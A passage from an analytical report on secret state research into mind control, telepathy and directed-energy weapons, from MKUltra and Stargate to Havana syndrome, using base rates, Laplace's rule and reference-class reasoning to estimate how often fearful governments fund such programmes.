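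Maire and LaMothe also described several recent Soviet attacks on the subject and the arrest of Eduard Naumov, who had been Ostrander and Schroeder's guide, but predicted that the research would continue, perhaps under another name. They had some reason to think so, since Soviet and East European researchers had written 49 of the 91 papers at the 1973 Prague psychotronics conference.

### RAND's arithmetic

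Van Dyke and Juncosa had already tested the budget figure in their RAND briefing of January 1973. They had heard estimates from Western visitors that ranged from nothing to between 12 and 20 million roubles a year. They knew that in 1968 Soviet research organisations of all kinds spent an average of 2,700 roubles per employee. Dividing one by the other gives the number of people such a budget would support:

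12,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 4,400

20,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 7,400

This would mean 220 to 370 people at each of twenty centres. No visitor had seen anything close to that. Vladimir Inyushin's laboratory in Alma-Ata, one of the two most important groups, had a staff of six or seven. Van Dyke and Juncosa therefore considered the figure "grossly inflated".

They judged that the visible Soviet effort was about the same size as the American one, perhaps slightly smaller. They also estimated that private donors and foundations were giving American parapsychologists several hundred thousand dollars a year. If the Soviet effort cost about the same, the DIA's figure of $21 million was more than twenty times too high.

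Their calculation, like Inlow's, assumes that a large budget would employ thousands of people, who would be hard to overlook. But visitors could see only the open laboratories, and the Soviet Union also had closed ones. In *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research*, a 1977 report, Hamilton concluded that there was a secret programme, mostly under the Ministry of Defence, and described a small number of well-funded institutions with competent staff. This fits later accounts of the secret telepathy tests in Moscow, so Van Dyke and Juncosa probably underestimated the total. But it doesn't support the DIA's figure, since a few closed institutions are far fewer than twenty centres. Even in the late 1980s, the most believable figure for Defence Ministry spending was about 6 million roubles a year.

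The Soviet Union may still have spent more on psychic research than the United States, especially before 1972, when the American government funded almost none. But no reliable evidence has emerged that Soviet researchers could read a mind, find a submarine or harm anyone by telepathy.

### An argument that survives any evidence

After rejecting the budget, Van Dyke and Juncosa added that if paranormal phenomena existed, Soviet research was more likely than American research to explain, control and apply them. They thought so because Soviet researchers tended to be physicists, biologists and engineers who looked for physical causes and built instruments to detect them. In most American experiments, volunteers guessed the symbols on cards, and scientists had learned very little from forty years of this work.

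The judgment is reasonable as a comparison of methods, and Van Dyke and Juncosa underlined the "if". They recommended that specialists study whether the phenomena were plausible, not that the United States start a race. But officials who wanted to spend money could easily use their sentence to justify it. Scientific American's *U.S. and Soviet spooks studied paranormal powers* later described the two men as worried that the Soviets might win.

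To see why the sentence is so useful to a supporter, one can write the expected harm from a Soviet breakthrough as

expected harm = p × q × D,

where p is the probability that psychic powers exist, q is the probability that the Soviets would master them first if they do, and D is the damage that would follow. Van Dyke and Juncosa were talking about q. Failed experiments reduce p, but they leave q as it was. Nobody can measure D, so a supporter who has to cut p to a tenth after a series of failures can make D ten times larger and arrive at the same answer.

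News from the Soviet Union did not help much either, because Americans could interpret almost any of it as a sign of danger. Publications showed that Soviet scientists were working on the subject, and a halt in publication could mean that the work had become secret. An American intelligence report in the CIA's files notes that Soviet authors had published one or two good articles in each of several fields in the 1960s and then nothing more. Its author admitted that the open literature did not show whether the work had ended or continued in secret, but thought that if it had continued with some success, the Soviets could be ahead.

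The CIA eventually no longer had to reason this way about missiles, because analysts could count launchers once satellites had photographed the likely sites. A launcher stands in one place, needs roads or railways, and looks much the same whatever its owner says about it. Photographs of all the Soviet parapsychology laboratories would have shown only buildings, and a stolen staff list would have revealed how many people worked there but not whether they had discovered anything. To learn that, the CIA would have needed the experimental results and someone able to judge them, and American experts could not agree even about American results. The missile gap was an official belief for four years, while some American officers still believed in a Soviet psychic lead in the 1980s.

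### Why do governments overestimate their rivals?

*Assessing Capabilities in International Politics* (Renshon, 2009) uses the missile gap as a case of "biased overestimation." The agencies' estimates from February 1960 fit that description, because all of them were far too high. If the agencies had merely been guessing, one would expect some estimates to be too low.

Part of the reason may be that analysts expect more blame for missing a threat than for inventing one. When Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, presented the reduced missile figures to two Senate committees in January 1960, sceptical senators questioned him into the evening about why the numbers had changed. Parkinson and Potter call it the roughest hearing of the controversy. Politicians could also gain from the higher numbers. John F. Kennedy, who was running for president, relied on the Air Force's figures and accused the government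 of letting the Soviets get ahead.

The people who know most about a threat are often the ones who would be paid to counter it, as were the Air Force, Mankind Research Unlimited and Russell Targ, the SRI physicist. A rival may also exaggerate its own strength, as Khrushchev did. In each case the source had a reason to make the rival look strong, and secrecy prevented others from checking.

But fear of a rival is sometimes justified. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. He wrote to Stalin in April, arguing that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb. The United States did have a secret bomb programme, and American scientists had agreed to withhold their results.

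American analysts reasoned in the same way when Soviet parapsychologists stopped publishing, but their evidence was much weaker. Silence is stronger evidence of a secret programme when it would be unlikely without one. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so its leading researchers were very unlikely to have all lost interest at once. Soviet parapsychologists had many ordinary reasons to stop publishing, including official disapproval and the risk of arrest.

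Suppose, using invented numbers, that each observer initially gave a secret programme a 10 per cent chance, and that such a programme would silence scientists 80 per cent of the time. If fission researchers would otherwise have gone quiet only 5 per cent of the time, Flyorov should have raised his estimate to about 64 per cent. If parapsychologists would have gone quiet 60 per cent of the time anyway, the American analysts should have raised theirs to only about 13 per cent.

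Stalin also had better evidence than Flyorov's letter. Since 1941, Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American research into an atomic bomb, which physicists had good reason to think possible. The Americans never had comparable evidence of a Soviet psychic weapon.

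## Which other programmes belong in the count, and where did states hold back?

MKUltra, Stargate and Soviet psychotronics are the best-known cases partly because each lasted for years and left papers and witnesses. A fair count should also include smaller programmes and cases where officials considered a similar idea but spent little or nothing on it.

Some reported programmes are too doubtful to include. Van Dyke and Juncosa heard of a Soviet plan to train cosmonauts to foresee accidents in space, but the report rested on the unverified word of one Soviet researcher. They left out allegations by Milan Ryzl, a Czech parapsychologist who defected in 1967, about the interest of the Soviet military and secret police, because they had not seen the intelligence files needed to check them. A case belongs in the count only if official records or a well-placed witness support it.

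### Microwaves in Moscow

In the spring of 1953, soon after the American embassy in Moscow moved into a new building, the Americans noticed that somebody was aiming microwaves at it. The beam came and went for the next nineteen years, according to an official question-and-answer sheet published by the National Security Archive, and did not stop until about 1979. The Americans did not know what the beam was for, but they could measure it with instruments, so they had firmer grounds for worry than they ever had about Soviet telepathy.

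The Soviets may have wanted to make diplomats ill or disturb their thinking. Soviet scientists took weak microwaves more seriously than Americans did, and their safety limit was 0.01 milliwatts per square centimetre, a thousandth of the American limit at the time. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) describes a less exotic theory, that the microwaves activated listening devices the Soviets had hidden in the building before the Americans moved in. Some of the evidence for this comes from an American technical survey in 1978, but the investigator's conclusions are still controversial.

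The Pentagon's advanced research agency examined the first possibility in Project Pandora, which ran from 1965 to about 1970. Its researchers exposed monkeys to microwaves like those in Moscow to look for changes in their behaviour. They found no evidence that the beam disrupted or harmed the animals, and in September 1967 a CIA analyst wrote that people exposed to it were "at no risk of injury". Such an experiment can more easily rule out an obvious effect on behaviour than a slow effect on health. Pentagon officials also planned secret experiments on humans, though nobody has shown that they carried them out.

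The government didn't tell most of the embassy's staff about the microwaves until 1976, when the ambassador, Walter Stoessel, reportedly threatened to resign unless they were briefed. National Security Archive's *Declassified Records Detail Diplomatic Efforts to End Microwave Radiation* (2022) quotes Henry Kissinger, then a senior American official, telling the Soviet ambassador, "We are trying to keep the thing quiet". President Gerald Ford complained to Leonid Brezhnev that the microwaves might endanger his employees' health, and the Soviet foreign minister called it an "imaginary issue".

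Pandora counts as an exploratory programme. It began twelve years after the Americans noticed the beam, so even a measurable signal from a rival did not prompt an immediate response. Ford's complaint shows that the worry outlasted the monkey experiments, but the government handled it through diplomacy and did not start a crash programme.

### Peptides, ears and envelopes

The main witness to Soviet research on mood-altering agents is Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. He moved to the United States in 1992 and, in a 1999 memoir, described work on peptides, short chains of amino acids that carry signals in the body, some of which might alter mood. He also wrote that he had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons after they renounced them in 1969. If his colleagues and superiors believed the same, this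 was another false gap.

Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but the mood research was only a small part of its work. The budget for that research is unknown, as is whether it produced anything usable. The programme probably existed, since Alibek was senior enough to know about it and other former Soviet weapons scientists have described research on peptides. But the evidence for its purpose is weak because it comes from Alibek's memoir alone.

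China's programme began after a Sichuan newspaper reported in March 1979 that a boy could read with his ears, and other children soon made similar claims. Something similar had happened in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. After several groups of scientific examiners certified that a woman, Rosa Kuleshova, could read print with her skin while blindfolded, people in villages across the country, mostly children, began to show the same ability. Van Dyke and Juncosa thought the experiments left plenty of room for fraud. Public interest faded, and no secret Soviet programme on reading by touch has come to light.

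The Chinese children had a more powerful supporter in Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who had led China's missile programme. He argued that "exceptional human functions" might open a new science, and a space-medicine institute in the defence establishment tested people who claimed to have them. In 1982, after sceptics had exposed some of the tricks, Communist Party officials told the press to stop promoting or attacking the subject but let a few researchers continue. The work was only partly secret, and nobody has shown that it produced a reliable ability. Neither the newspaper story nor Qian's enthusiasm depended on a belief that another country was ahead.

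Britain's study of remote viewing, in 2001 and 2002, cost about £18,000, less than a hundredth of what the Americans had spent in their most expensive year. The Ministry of Defence first wanted to test people who advertised psychic powers on the internet. When they refused, it used untrained volunteers, who wore blindfolds and tried to describe pictures in sealed envelopes. About 28 per cent of them came close, but that figure means little unless we know how often guesses would have come equally close. The ministry decided that remote viewing was of little use and stopped. The CIA had publicly abandoned the technique six years earlier, so Britain can hardly have been trying to catch up. The ministry has not clearly explained why it started the study.

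### Where states held back

In 1963 the US Air Force's Cambridge Research Laboratories reported on a test that Van Dyke and Juncosa later called the most ambitious and careful attempt to verify telepathy. A machine chose digits at random and recorded the guesses of 37 volunteers, which removed the usual opportunities for cheating and careless scoring. The volunteers made 55,500 guesses, some before the machine had chosen the digit, and did not score significantly above chance.

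The test was large enough to detect even a small effect. With ten digits to choose from, chance alone should give about 5,550 correct answers, and the total should differ from that by more than 140 only about one time in twenty. If the volunteers had been right 10.5 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, they would have had nearly 280 extra correct answers. But they had no special reputation as psychics and no training. Soviet researchers preferred subjects who seemed gifted, believed that people could also be trained in telepathy, and doubted that statistical tests were a good way to look for it. A supporter of psychic research could therefore accept the Air Force's result and still ask for money to test somebody like Ingo Swann.

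The Air Force did not follow the test with a larger programme for some time. In the late 1970s, another part of the Air Force took over much of the funding for remote viewing at SRI. The CIA had also waited about a decade after its 1961 review of extrasensory perception before returning to the subject. In both cases, officials had examined the idea at little expense and put it aside, but their decision did not bind later officials.

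The CIA's refusal to consider brain surgery was narrower. According to the National Security Archive, an April 1952 memo by a staff member discussed an unnamed consultant's suggestions for ARTICHOKE. The staff member called some of them "controversial" and noted that the agency would "under no circumstances" consider lobotomy or other brain surgery as an "operative measure". The suggestions included research on drugs that interrogators could hide in food, cigarettes or Coca-Cola, or give as part of an ordinary vaccination.

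The CIA may have rejected surgery partly on moral grounds, but surgery also suited covert work poorly because it needs an operating theatre and leaves a scar. A year later, people at an ARTICHOKE meeting agreed that they had to find somewhere "large numbers of bodies would be used for research and experimentation". The CIA had ruled out one method while expanding its search for other ways to control people, so the memo does not show that a government decided against a programme despite feeling threatened.

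The "memory transfer" experiments of the 1960s are a better example of an idea that states seem not to have pursued. James McConnell, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, trained flatworms to react to a light, fed them to untrained worms, and reported that the worms that ate them learned faster. Other scientists injected untrained rats with material from the brains of trained ones. If memories were chemicals that one animal could pass to another, an army might have hoped to teach a language or a skill by injection. In 1966, 23 scientists from several laboratories reported that they could not reproduce the effect in rats, and most researchers lost interest over the following decade.

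No secret programme on memory transfer has come to light. One reason may be that university scientists were already testing the idea and publishing their failures, so a government could learn the answer by reading the journals. No state seems to have believed that a rival had mastered it, either. The destroyed MKUltra files may have contained something on the subject, but there is no particular reason to think so.

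No secret French, West German or Japanese programme comparable to Stargate has become public, although these rich countries also had the money for cheap experiments. West Germany had a well-known parapsychologist, Hans Bender, but he worked openly at the University of Freiburg. In Japan, the electronics company Sony ran a small laboratory on extrasensory perception in the 1990s. France stands out because the Nautilus hoax started in French magazines and the French navy also wanted nuclear submarines.

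This is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem. Americans learned about MKUltra through congressional investigations and a freedom of information law, and much of what we know about the Soviet work came out as the Soviet state collapsed. Britain released its remote-viewing study in 2007, two years after its own freedom of information law took full effect. An £18,000 study in Paris or Tokyo could easily have stayed secret, though a programme as long as Stargate would have been harder to hide.

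These countries may also have felt little need to compete. France and West Germany were American allies, and neither had an obvious reason to fear falling behind in psychic research. A forecaster would learn most from a government that feared a rival's lead in mind technology, had the means to respond, and chose to do nothing, but none of the examples here clearly fits.

### The brain-weapon allegations since 2016

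On 16 December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes. It accused them of using biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The department did not describe a weapon or publish evidence that one worked, so the notice shows only what American officials suspected. The restrictions also show that a government can respond to a perceived gap by trying to slow its rival, with or without a programme of its own.

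The larger dispute concerns American officials who believe they were attacked. In late 2016, diplomats in Havana began to report severe headaches, vertigo and other symptoms, and colleagues around the world later reported them too. By January 2026, more than 1,500 officials had reported what became known as Havana syndrome, according to CBS News' *Device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome obtained by U.S. government*. Some were so ill that they had to leave their jobs.

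Investigators have disagreed about the cause of Havana Syndrome from the start. In an internal report from 2019, the FBI considered "social contagion", in which symptoms spread through fear and suggestion. David Relman, a professor of medicine at Stanford, led two expert panels that reported in 2020 and 2022. He told CBS News, in *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*, that both found that radio-frequency or microwave energy was the most plausible explanation for some cases. The panels drew on earlier, mostly Soviet research into the effects of such energy.

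In 2023 the American intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the reported injuries, and most of them repeated this judgment in January 2025. By then, two agencies thought there was a "roughly even chance" that an adversary had developed a device capable of harming people, but they did not link such a device to the injuries.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments in June 2026. Her office accused the analysts of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing other interpretations and relying on an ethically flawed medical study, according to *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026). These are serious complaints about the agencies' methods, but they do not show that the opposite conclusion is true. Lillis also reports that strong disagreement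 remained and that officials had previously found other explanations for the vast majority of cases.

The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to treat the subject as a weapons question. In February 2026 it moved the team responsible for these cases to its research and engineering office, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Moves AHI Cross-Functional Team to R&E Office*. In July it renamed the team "Directed Energy Bio-Effects" and said it had paid nearly $3 million in compensation, according to a press release reproduced in Ber's *AHI is Now Called DEBE*. The new name suggests that directed energy is the cause, but the release contained no evidence for this.

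### The device in the backpack

In the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, the US government secretly bought a device that emits pulses of radio waves. It cost more than $10 million, fits in a backpack and contains Russian parts. CBS News reported that the Pentagon had tested it for more than a year. In March 2026 the network's programme *60 Minutes* cited confidential sources who said the military had tried it on rats and sheep. Dir.bg's *САЩ тествали енергийното оръжие зад "Хаванския синдром" върху животни*, a Bulgarian summary of the broadcast, adds that the animals reportedly had injuries resembling the human symptoms. A follow-up, CBS News' *60 Minutes Havana Syndrome report finds U.S. government tested energy weapon*, makes a weaker claim, that the government is "believed to be testing it on animals".

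Several news organisations have reported the purchase, so it probably happened. The animal injuries are much less certain, because no peer-reviewed study has confirmed them. The sellers, reportedly a Russian criminal network, also had a motive to tell the Americans that it was the device they were looking for. If the test results are genuine, they would weaken one of the main objections to the weapon theory. The CIA had believed that such a weapon would need to be as big as a truck, and T-invariant's *Havana Syndrome — Forever?* still finds it unclear how anyone could build and conceal a small but powerful one. Even a working device would not show that anyone had used it against a diplomat.

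Strobel and Nakashima report in *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway* that a Norwegian government scientist built a machine that emitted strong microwave pulses and, in 2024, tested it on himself to prove that such devices were harmless. He then developed neurological symptoms. Because he had expected to feel nothing, suggestion is a less likely explanation than it would be for a frightened diplomat. But this was a single case with no control group, and an official quoted by LBC said his symptoms did not exactly match the classic cases. Pardesi, reporting for Reuters, could not immediately verify the story.

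Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, the *60 Minutes* producers who covered Havana Syndrome for years, set out the accusation against Russia in a 2026 book. The New York Times' *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026) calls the book the strongest case yet that Russian agents carried out deliberate attacks. According to iefimerida's *«Σαν να με χτυπούσαν με ρόπαλο στο κεφάλι»*, a Greek summary of a *Guardian* article, the evidence includes phones linked to Russian agents and the fact that many victims worked on matters of interest to Russia. Russia denies using such weapons.

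Those links would be more persuasive if investigators knew how often the same agents were near American officials who stayed well. Russian intelligence officers work in many of the same cities as American ones, and many American spies and diplomats deal with Russia. With more than 1,500 reports, some will coincide with a Russian agent's visit by chance.

In the autumn of 2026 the journalist Catherine Herridge reported that at least six people with suspicious symptoms had been treated since the summer at Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington. When Blick's *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains* repeated the story, the hospital had not replied to her and the cause was still unknown.

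The American purchase and tests count as an exploratory programme prompted by fear of a rival. The alleged Russian and Chinese weapons do not yet count as programmes, because the suspicion that prompted the American work does not prove what the rivals did. All of these cases resemble brain emulation less than MKUltra or Stargate did, because a device can injure a brain without reading, controlling or copying a mind.

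The table lists every case, including the doubtful ones.

| Case | Trigger | Scale | Outcome | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKUltra and its predecessors, 1950–64 | Fear of communist mind control; wish for an offensive tool | 149 known subprojects; total cost unknown | Some drugs used in interrogations; no reliable mind control | Good on funding, poor on results |
| Soviet telepathy research and psychotronics, 1920s–1991 | Scientists' own interest; later helped by an American hoax | Many institutes; total cost unknown | No reliable capability shown | Patchy; many files closed |
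| Stargate, 1972–95 | Reports of Soviet research; striking early tests | About $20 million | No operational value found | Good |
| Project Pandora, about 1965–70 | Soviet microwaves aimed at the embassy | Animal experiments; human tests planned | No harm to monkeys found | Good on the signal and the main result |
| Soviet mood-altering agents, 1970s–80s | Possibly a belief in secret American weapons | Small part of a very large weapons programme | Unknown | Mainly one insider's memoir |
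| Chinese "exceptional human functions", from 1979 | Newspaper story; Qian's backing | Small groups, some in defence institutes | No reliable ability shown | Fair on its existence, poor on cost |
| British remote viewing, 2001–02 | Unclear | About £18,000 | Judged of little use; stopped | Good; official report released |
| American tests of a pulsed-energy device, from 2024 | Suspected attacks on officials | More than $10 million for the device | Animal injuries alleged, not confirmed | Fair on the purchase, weak on the results |
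| CIA review of extrasensory perception, 1961 | An official's curiosity | One outside review | No further work for about a decade | Fair; an insider's account |
| US Air Force telepathy test, 1963 | Unclear | 37 volunteers | Nothing significantly above chance; no known larger programme followed at once | Good |
| CIA and brain surgery, 1952 | A consultant's suggestions | None | Ruled out as an operational method | One memo; other methods continued |
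| Memory transfer, 1960s | Published animal experiments | Open university research | No secret programme known | Good on the science; weak on state restraint |
| France, West Germany and Japan | No known fear of a rival's lead | No comparable secret programme known | None known | Weak; small studies could remain secret |
| Alleged Chinese brain-control weapons, 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | American trade restrictions; no weapon shown | Allegation |
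| Alleged Russian energy weapon, from 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Use against Americans not established | Allegation; official judgments have changed |

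## What rate of pursuit can be drawn from these cases?

In four of the Cold War cases, a government had some reason to fear a rival's lead and paid for research: MKUltra, the Soviet telepathy work that revived around 1960, Stargate and Project Pandora. It would be naive to divide four by four and conclude that fearful governments always pursue such technology. "Pursue" here means only paying for at least an exploratory programme.

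Four cases are too few for that much confidence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for small samples, which he applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Four pursuits in four cases give 5/6, or 83 per cent.

Laplace's method starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then weights each rate by how well it predicts the record. A rate of 90 per cent would produce four pursuits in a row about 66 per cent of the time, while a rate of 50 per cent would do so only about 6 per cent of the time. The weighted average of all the rates is 5/6, which is also the result of adding one imaginary pursuit and one imaginary refusal to the count.

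The estimate is imprecise. The same calculation gives a one in twenty chance that the true rate is below 55 per cent. The estimate also depends on the cases being independent and on historians being as likely to hear of a refusal as of a programme, and neither is true here.

### The missing refusals

Any list of known cases will tend to contain too many pursuits, because refusals leave fewer records.

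*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from economics of how badly such a list can mislead. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which grew fast. Governments there kept workers under tight control, and the scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression across a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and the relationship disappeared.

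Choosing cases by region was just as risky. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, compared with 7 per cent in the larger set, because East Asian economies grew unusually fast. Relying on American and Soviet programmes carries a similar risk, since two superpowers with large secret budgets were probably more willing than most states to fund strange ideas.

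The size of the error depends on how often each kind of decision comes to light. Let p be the true rate of pursuit, a the chance that a pursuit becomes known, and b the chance that a refusal leaves a record. Then

observed share of pursuits = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. Out of 100 fearful governments, 30 start a programme and historians learn of 15. The other 70 refuse, and historians learn of 7. The record then contains 22 cases, 15 of them pursuits, so the observed share of pursuits is 0.68, more than twice the true rate.

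Only the ratio of a to b matters. If pursuits are five times as likely to become known as refusals, as in this example, Laplace's method gives a rate of pursuit of about 70 per cent for four pursuits in four cases, instead of 83 per cent.

Secrecy can also make the observed share too low. If only one pursuit in twenty became known, and the other numbers stayed the same, the observed share would be 18 per cent instead of the true 30. This could well have happened for some periods. According to *Unconventional research in USSR and Russia*, the files on prewar experiments by the Soviet secret police were still classified some eighty years later.

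A programme as large as MKUltra, which involved 80 outside institutions, is probably much more likely to become public than a decision not to run one. For cheap studies, the chances may be close. Britain's £18,000 test of remote viewing can't have produced much more paper than a decision not to hold it would have, and an agency may keep a study secret for longer than a refusal.

Nobody can work out a and b from the known cases alone. We would expect to see four pursuits in four cases if nearly every fearful government acts, but also if refusals hardly ever leave a trace. A researcher could learn more by counting all the proposals one agency received over several years and how many it turned down. A single well-documented refusal by a fearful government would lower Laplace's estimate from 5/6 to 5/7.

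### Four cases or two?

Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are independent, but the American and Soviet programmes influenced each other. The Nautilus hoax probably helped Soviet researchers get money, and Soviet research helped to start Stargate. Kernbach thinks that people in both countries probably cited the other side's work when they asked for funding.

MKUltra and Stargate also shared an early sponsor, the CIA's technical staff. An office that has funded one unlikely idea may well be more willing to fund another.

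Statisticians sometimes allow for this by calculating an effective number of cases,

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between cases. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each simply repeats the others. With four cases, an r of one third gives an effective number of two. Laplace's rule then gives 3/4. If r were 1, there would be only one effective case and the rule would give 2/3.

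Nobody has measured r for secret programmes, so the figure of two effective cases is a judgment, though it is easier to defend than four. With the earlier assumption about missing refusals, two effective cases give an estimate of about 64 per cent. Laplace's rule gives 50 per cent with no cases, so on these assumptions the history raises the estimate by only 14 percentage points.

Splitting programmes up could also inflate the count. BLUEBIRD, ARTICHOKE and MKUltra had separate names and budgets, but they were stages of one agency's search for the same thing. Treating them as three cases would make the record six out of six and raise the estimate to 7/8.

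### Pursuit with and without fear

Even an accurate rate of pursuit among fearful governments would not show that fear made them act, because governments that felt safe might have funded the same research just as often. Finding out whether fear matters requires comparing the two groups.

Geddes did this for a well-known theory of revolution. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. Geddes turned to Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary, and checked whether revolution followed within twenty years of a serious defeat in war. It did once, in Bolivia. Seven other defeats led to no revolution, and Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. The theory looked much weaker once Geddes included threats that didn't lead to revolution,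 though she didn't claim to have refuted it, since she hadn't chosen the countries at random.

The same kind of table for secret research on minds looks like this:

| | Paid for research | No known programme |
|---|---|---|
| Feared a rival's lead | MKUltra; Soviet telepathy research from about 1960; Stargate; Pandora | No clear case |
| No known fear of a rival's lead | Soviet telepathy research of the 1930s; Chinese research on "exceptional human functions"; British remote viewing | France; West Germany; Japan |

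Soviet telepathy research appears in both rows because the state funded it with and without a known fear of the Americans. So fear was not necessary for funding, although it may have affected the amount. If the closed files showed that officials in the 1930s believed a foreign power was ahead, the 1930s case would move to the top row.

The table is weak evidence that fear matters. All four fearful governments acted, compared with three of the six others, and Laplace's rule gives estimated rates of 83 and 50 per cent. That is a large gap, but if fear made no difference, four cases picked at random from these ten would all be pursuits one time in six.

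The 50 per cent is also fragile, because nobody has a principled way to decide how many quiet countries to include. Canada, Italy, Sweden and many others could join France in the bottom right of the table. With thirty quiet countries instead of three, the rate without fear would fall to 11 per cent, and fear would appear to matter a great deal. A fairer comparison would include only countries where somebody had proposed such research to the government, but for most countries there is no list of such proposals.

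The date a history ends can also change how a case is counted. Geddes discusses a study of inflation in Chile that ended in 1961, when a new government seemed to have brought prices under control. Inflation later returned, and the study's conclusion no longer looked reasonable. Similarly, the CIA's 1961 review of extrasensory perception would count as a refusal in a history that ended in 1970, but as a prelude to Stargate in one that ended in 1973. The table omits the review for this reason, along with the Air Force's 1963 telepathy test.

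Fear and funding may also go together because the same people promote both, as Russell Targ did. If enthusiasts like him usually supply the frightening reports, a government that receives no such reports may also have nobody to hire. Calming a government's fears would then do less to prevent a programme than the table suggests.

Historians can reduce some of these problems by setting a rule for selecting cases before they look at the outcomes. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated different selection rules and found that some are much more reliable than others for identifying causes.

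### A different rate for each outcome

So far, this report has counted any government that paid for a cheap study as a pursuer. None of the four fearful governments mounted a crash programme, and none obtained a reliable means of controlling or reading minds. Laplace's rule therefore gives a very different probability for funding a study than for either of those outcomes.

| Outcome | Record | Estimate from four cases | Estimate from two effective cases |
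|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory programme | 4 of 4 | 83% | 75% |
| Crash programme | 0 of 4 | 17% | 25% |
| Working capability | 0 of 4 | 17% | 25% |

Allowing for dependence between the cases lowers the estimate for exploratory programmes but raises the others, because weaker evidence leaves every estimate closer to the 50 per cent from which Laplace's rule starts. The 17 per cent for crash programmes comes entirely from the imaginary case that the rule adds, since no real crash programme occurred. The record also leaves out governments that refused to pay for even a cheap study. Those governments did not pay for a crash programme either, so including them would lower the 17 per cent.

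The figure for a working capability is even less informative. Unlike a government's decision to build a crash programme, whether telepathy works depends on nature rather than people. If telepathy is impossible, Stargate and the Soviet research were bound to fail, and so was any similar programme. Their failures are almost no evidence about a technology that works by different means. The estimate also depends on what counts as a working capability. The CIA did use drugs in interrogations, and a forecaster who counted that would have one success in four and an estimate of 33 per cent.

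### Which cases are comparable?

Changing the reference class can change these estimates more than any of the corrections. Suppose a forecaster counts every case in which a state believed a rival was ahead in an important technology, and so adds the bomber gap, the missile gap and the Soviet atomic bomb project to the four mind programmes. All three led to crash programmes or something close to them, and produced working weapons. The count becomes three crash programmes in seven cases, which raises Laplace's estimate from 17 to 44 per cent. However, the three added cases are famous because they were so large, so the new figure has its own selection problem.

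Philosophers call this dependence on the chosen class the reference class problem. Most had treated it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it, including some that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster who calls 83 per cent a personal opinion still has to explain why these cases should shape that opinion and others should not.

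The choice of reference class can change an estimate enormously, though evidently more for some questions than for others. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) applied several classes to the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would cause human extinction by 2070. The starting probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. For how much control such AI would have over humanity's current resources, the range was only 5 to 60 per cent.

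*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class across many predictions made together, but cannot solve it for a single prediction. An insurer with a million drivers can check which groupings predict accidents, but someone asking what one government will do about one technology has nothing comparable to check.

Research on forecasting still supports the use of base rates. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course in geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. The course took less than an hour, and its first lesson was to start from a base rate. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a group that did not take it, as measured by Brier scores, which average the squared difference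 between each forecast and what happened.

This is good evidence for the course as a whole, but base rates were only one of its ten lessons and may account for only part of its effect. The tournament questions also had answers that the organisers could check, and many concerned events with plenty of precedents, such as elections and treaties.

Forecasters with few precedents can give the record less weight and rely more on a broader class of cases. Laplace's rule sets the weights according to the number of precedents. With four cases, the record supplies two thirds of the estimate and the initial 50 per cent supplies one third, while with two cases each supplies half. Forecasters can also start from a different figure. If a broad survey of government research suggested that 20 per cent of such fears lead to crash programmes (an invented figure), giving it the same one-third weight would lower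 the four-case estimate from 17 to about 7 per cent.

### The case for giving no number

One could reasonably refuse to give a number. The record has four cases, from two governments that influenced each other. Historians know of these cases partly because the governments acted, and every correction depends on quantities nobody has measured. An official who reads "64 per cent" may not realise how much of the figure came from assumptions.

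The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing it from a reliable theory, or exercising judgment. They argue that extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, and that judgments of its probability vary wildly. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and professional forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but the more worried experts still gave probabilities at least a hundred times higher than the less worried forecasters.

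A good record on elections does not show that a forecaster can predict such an event. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

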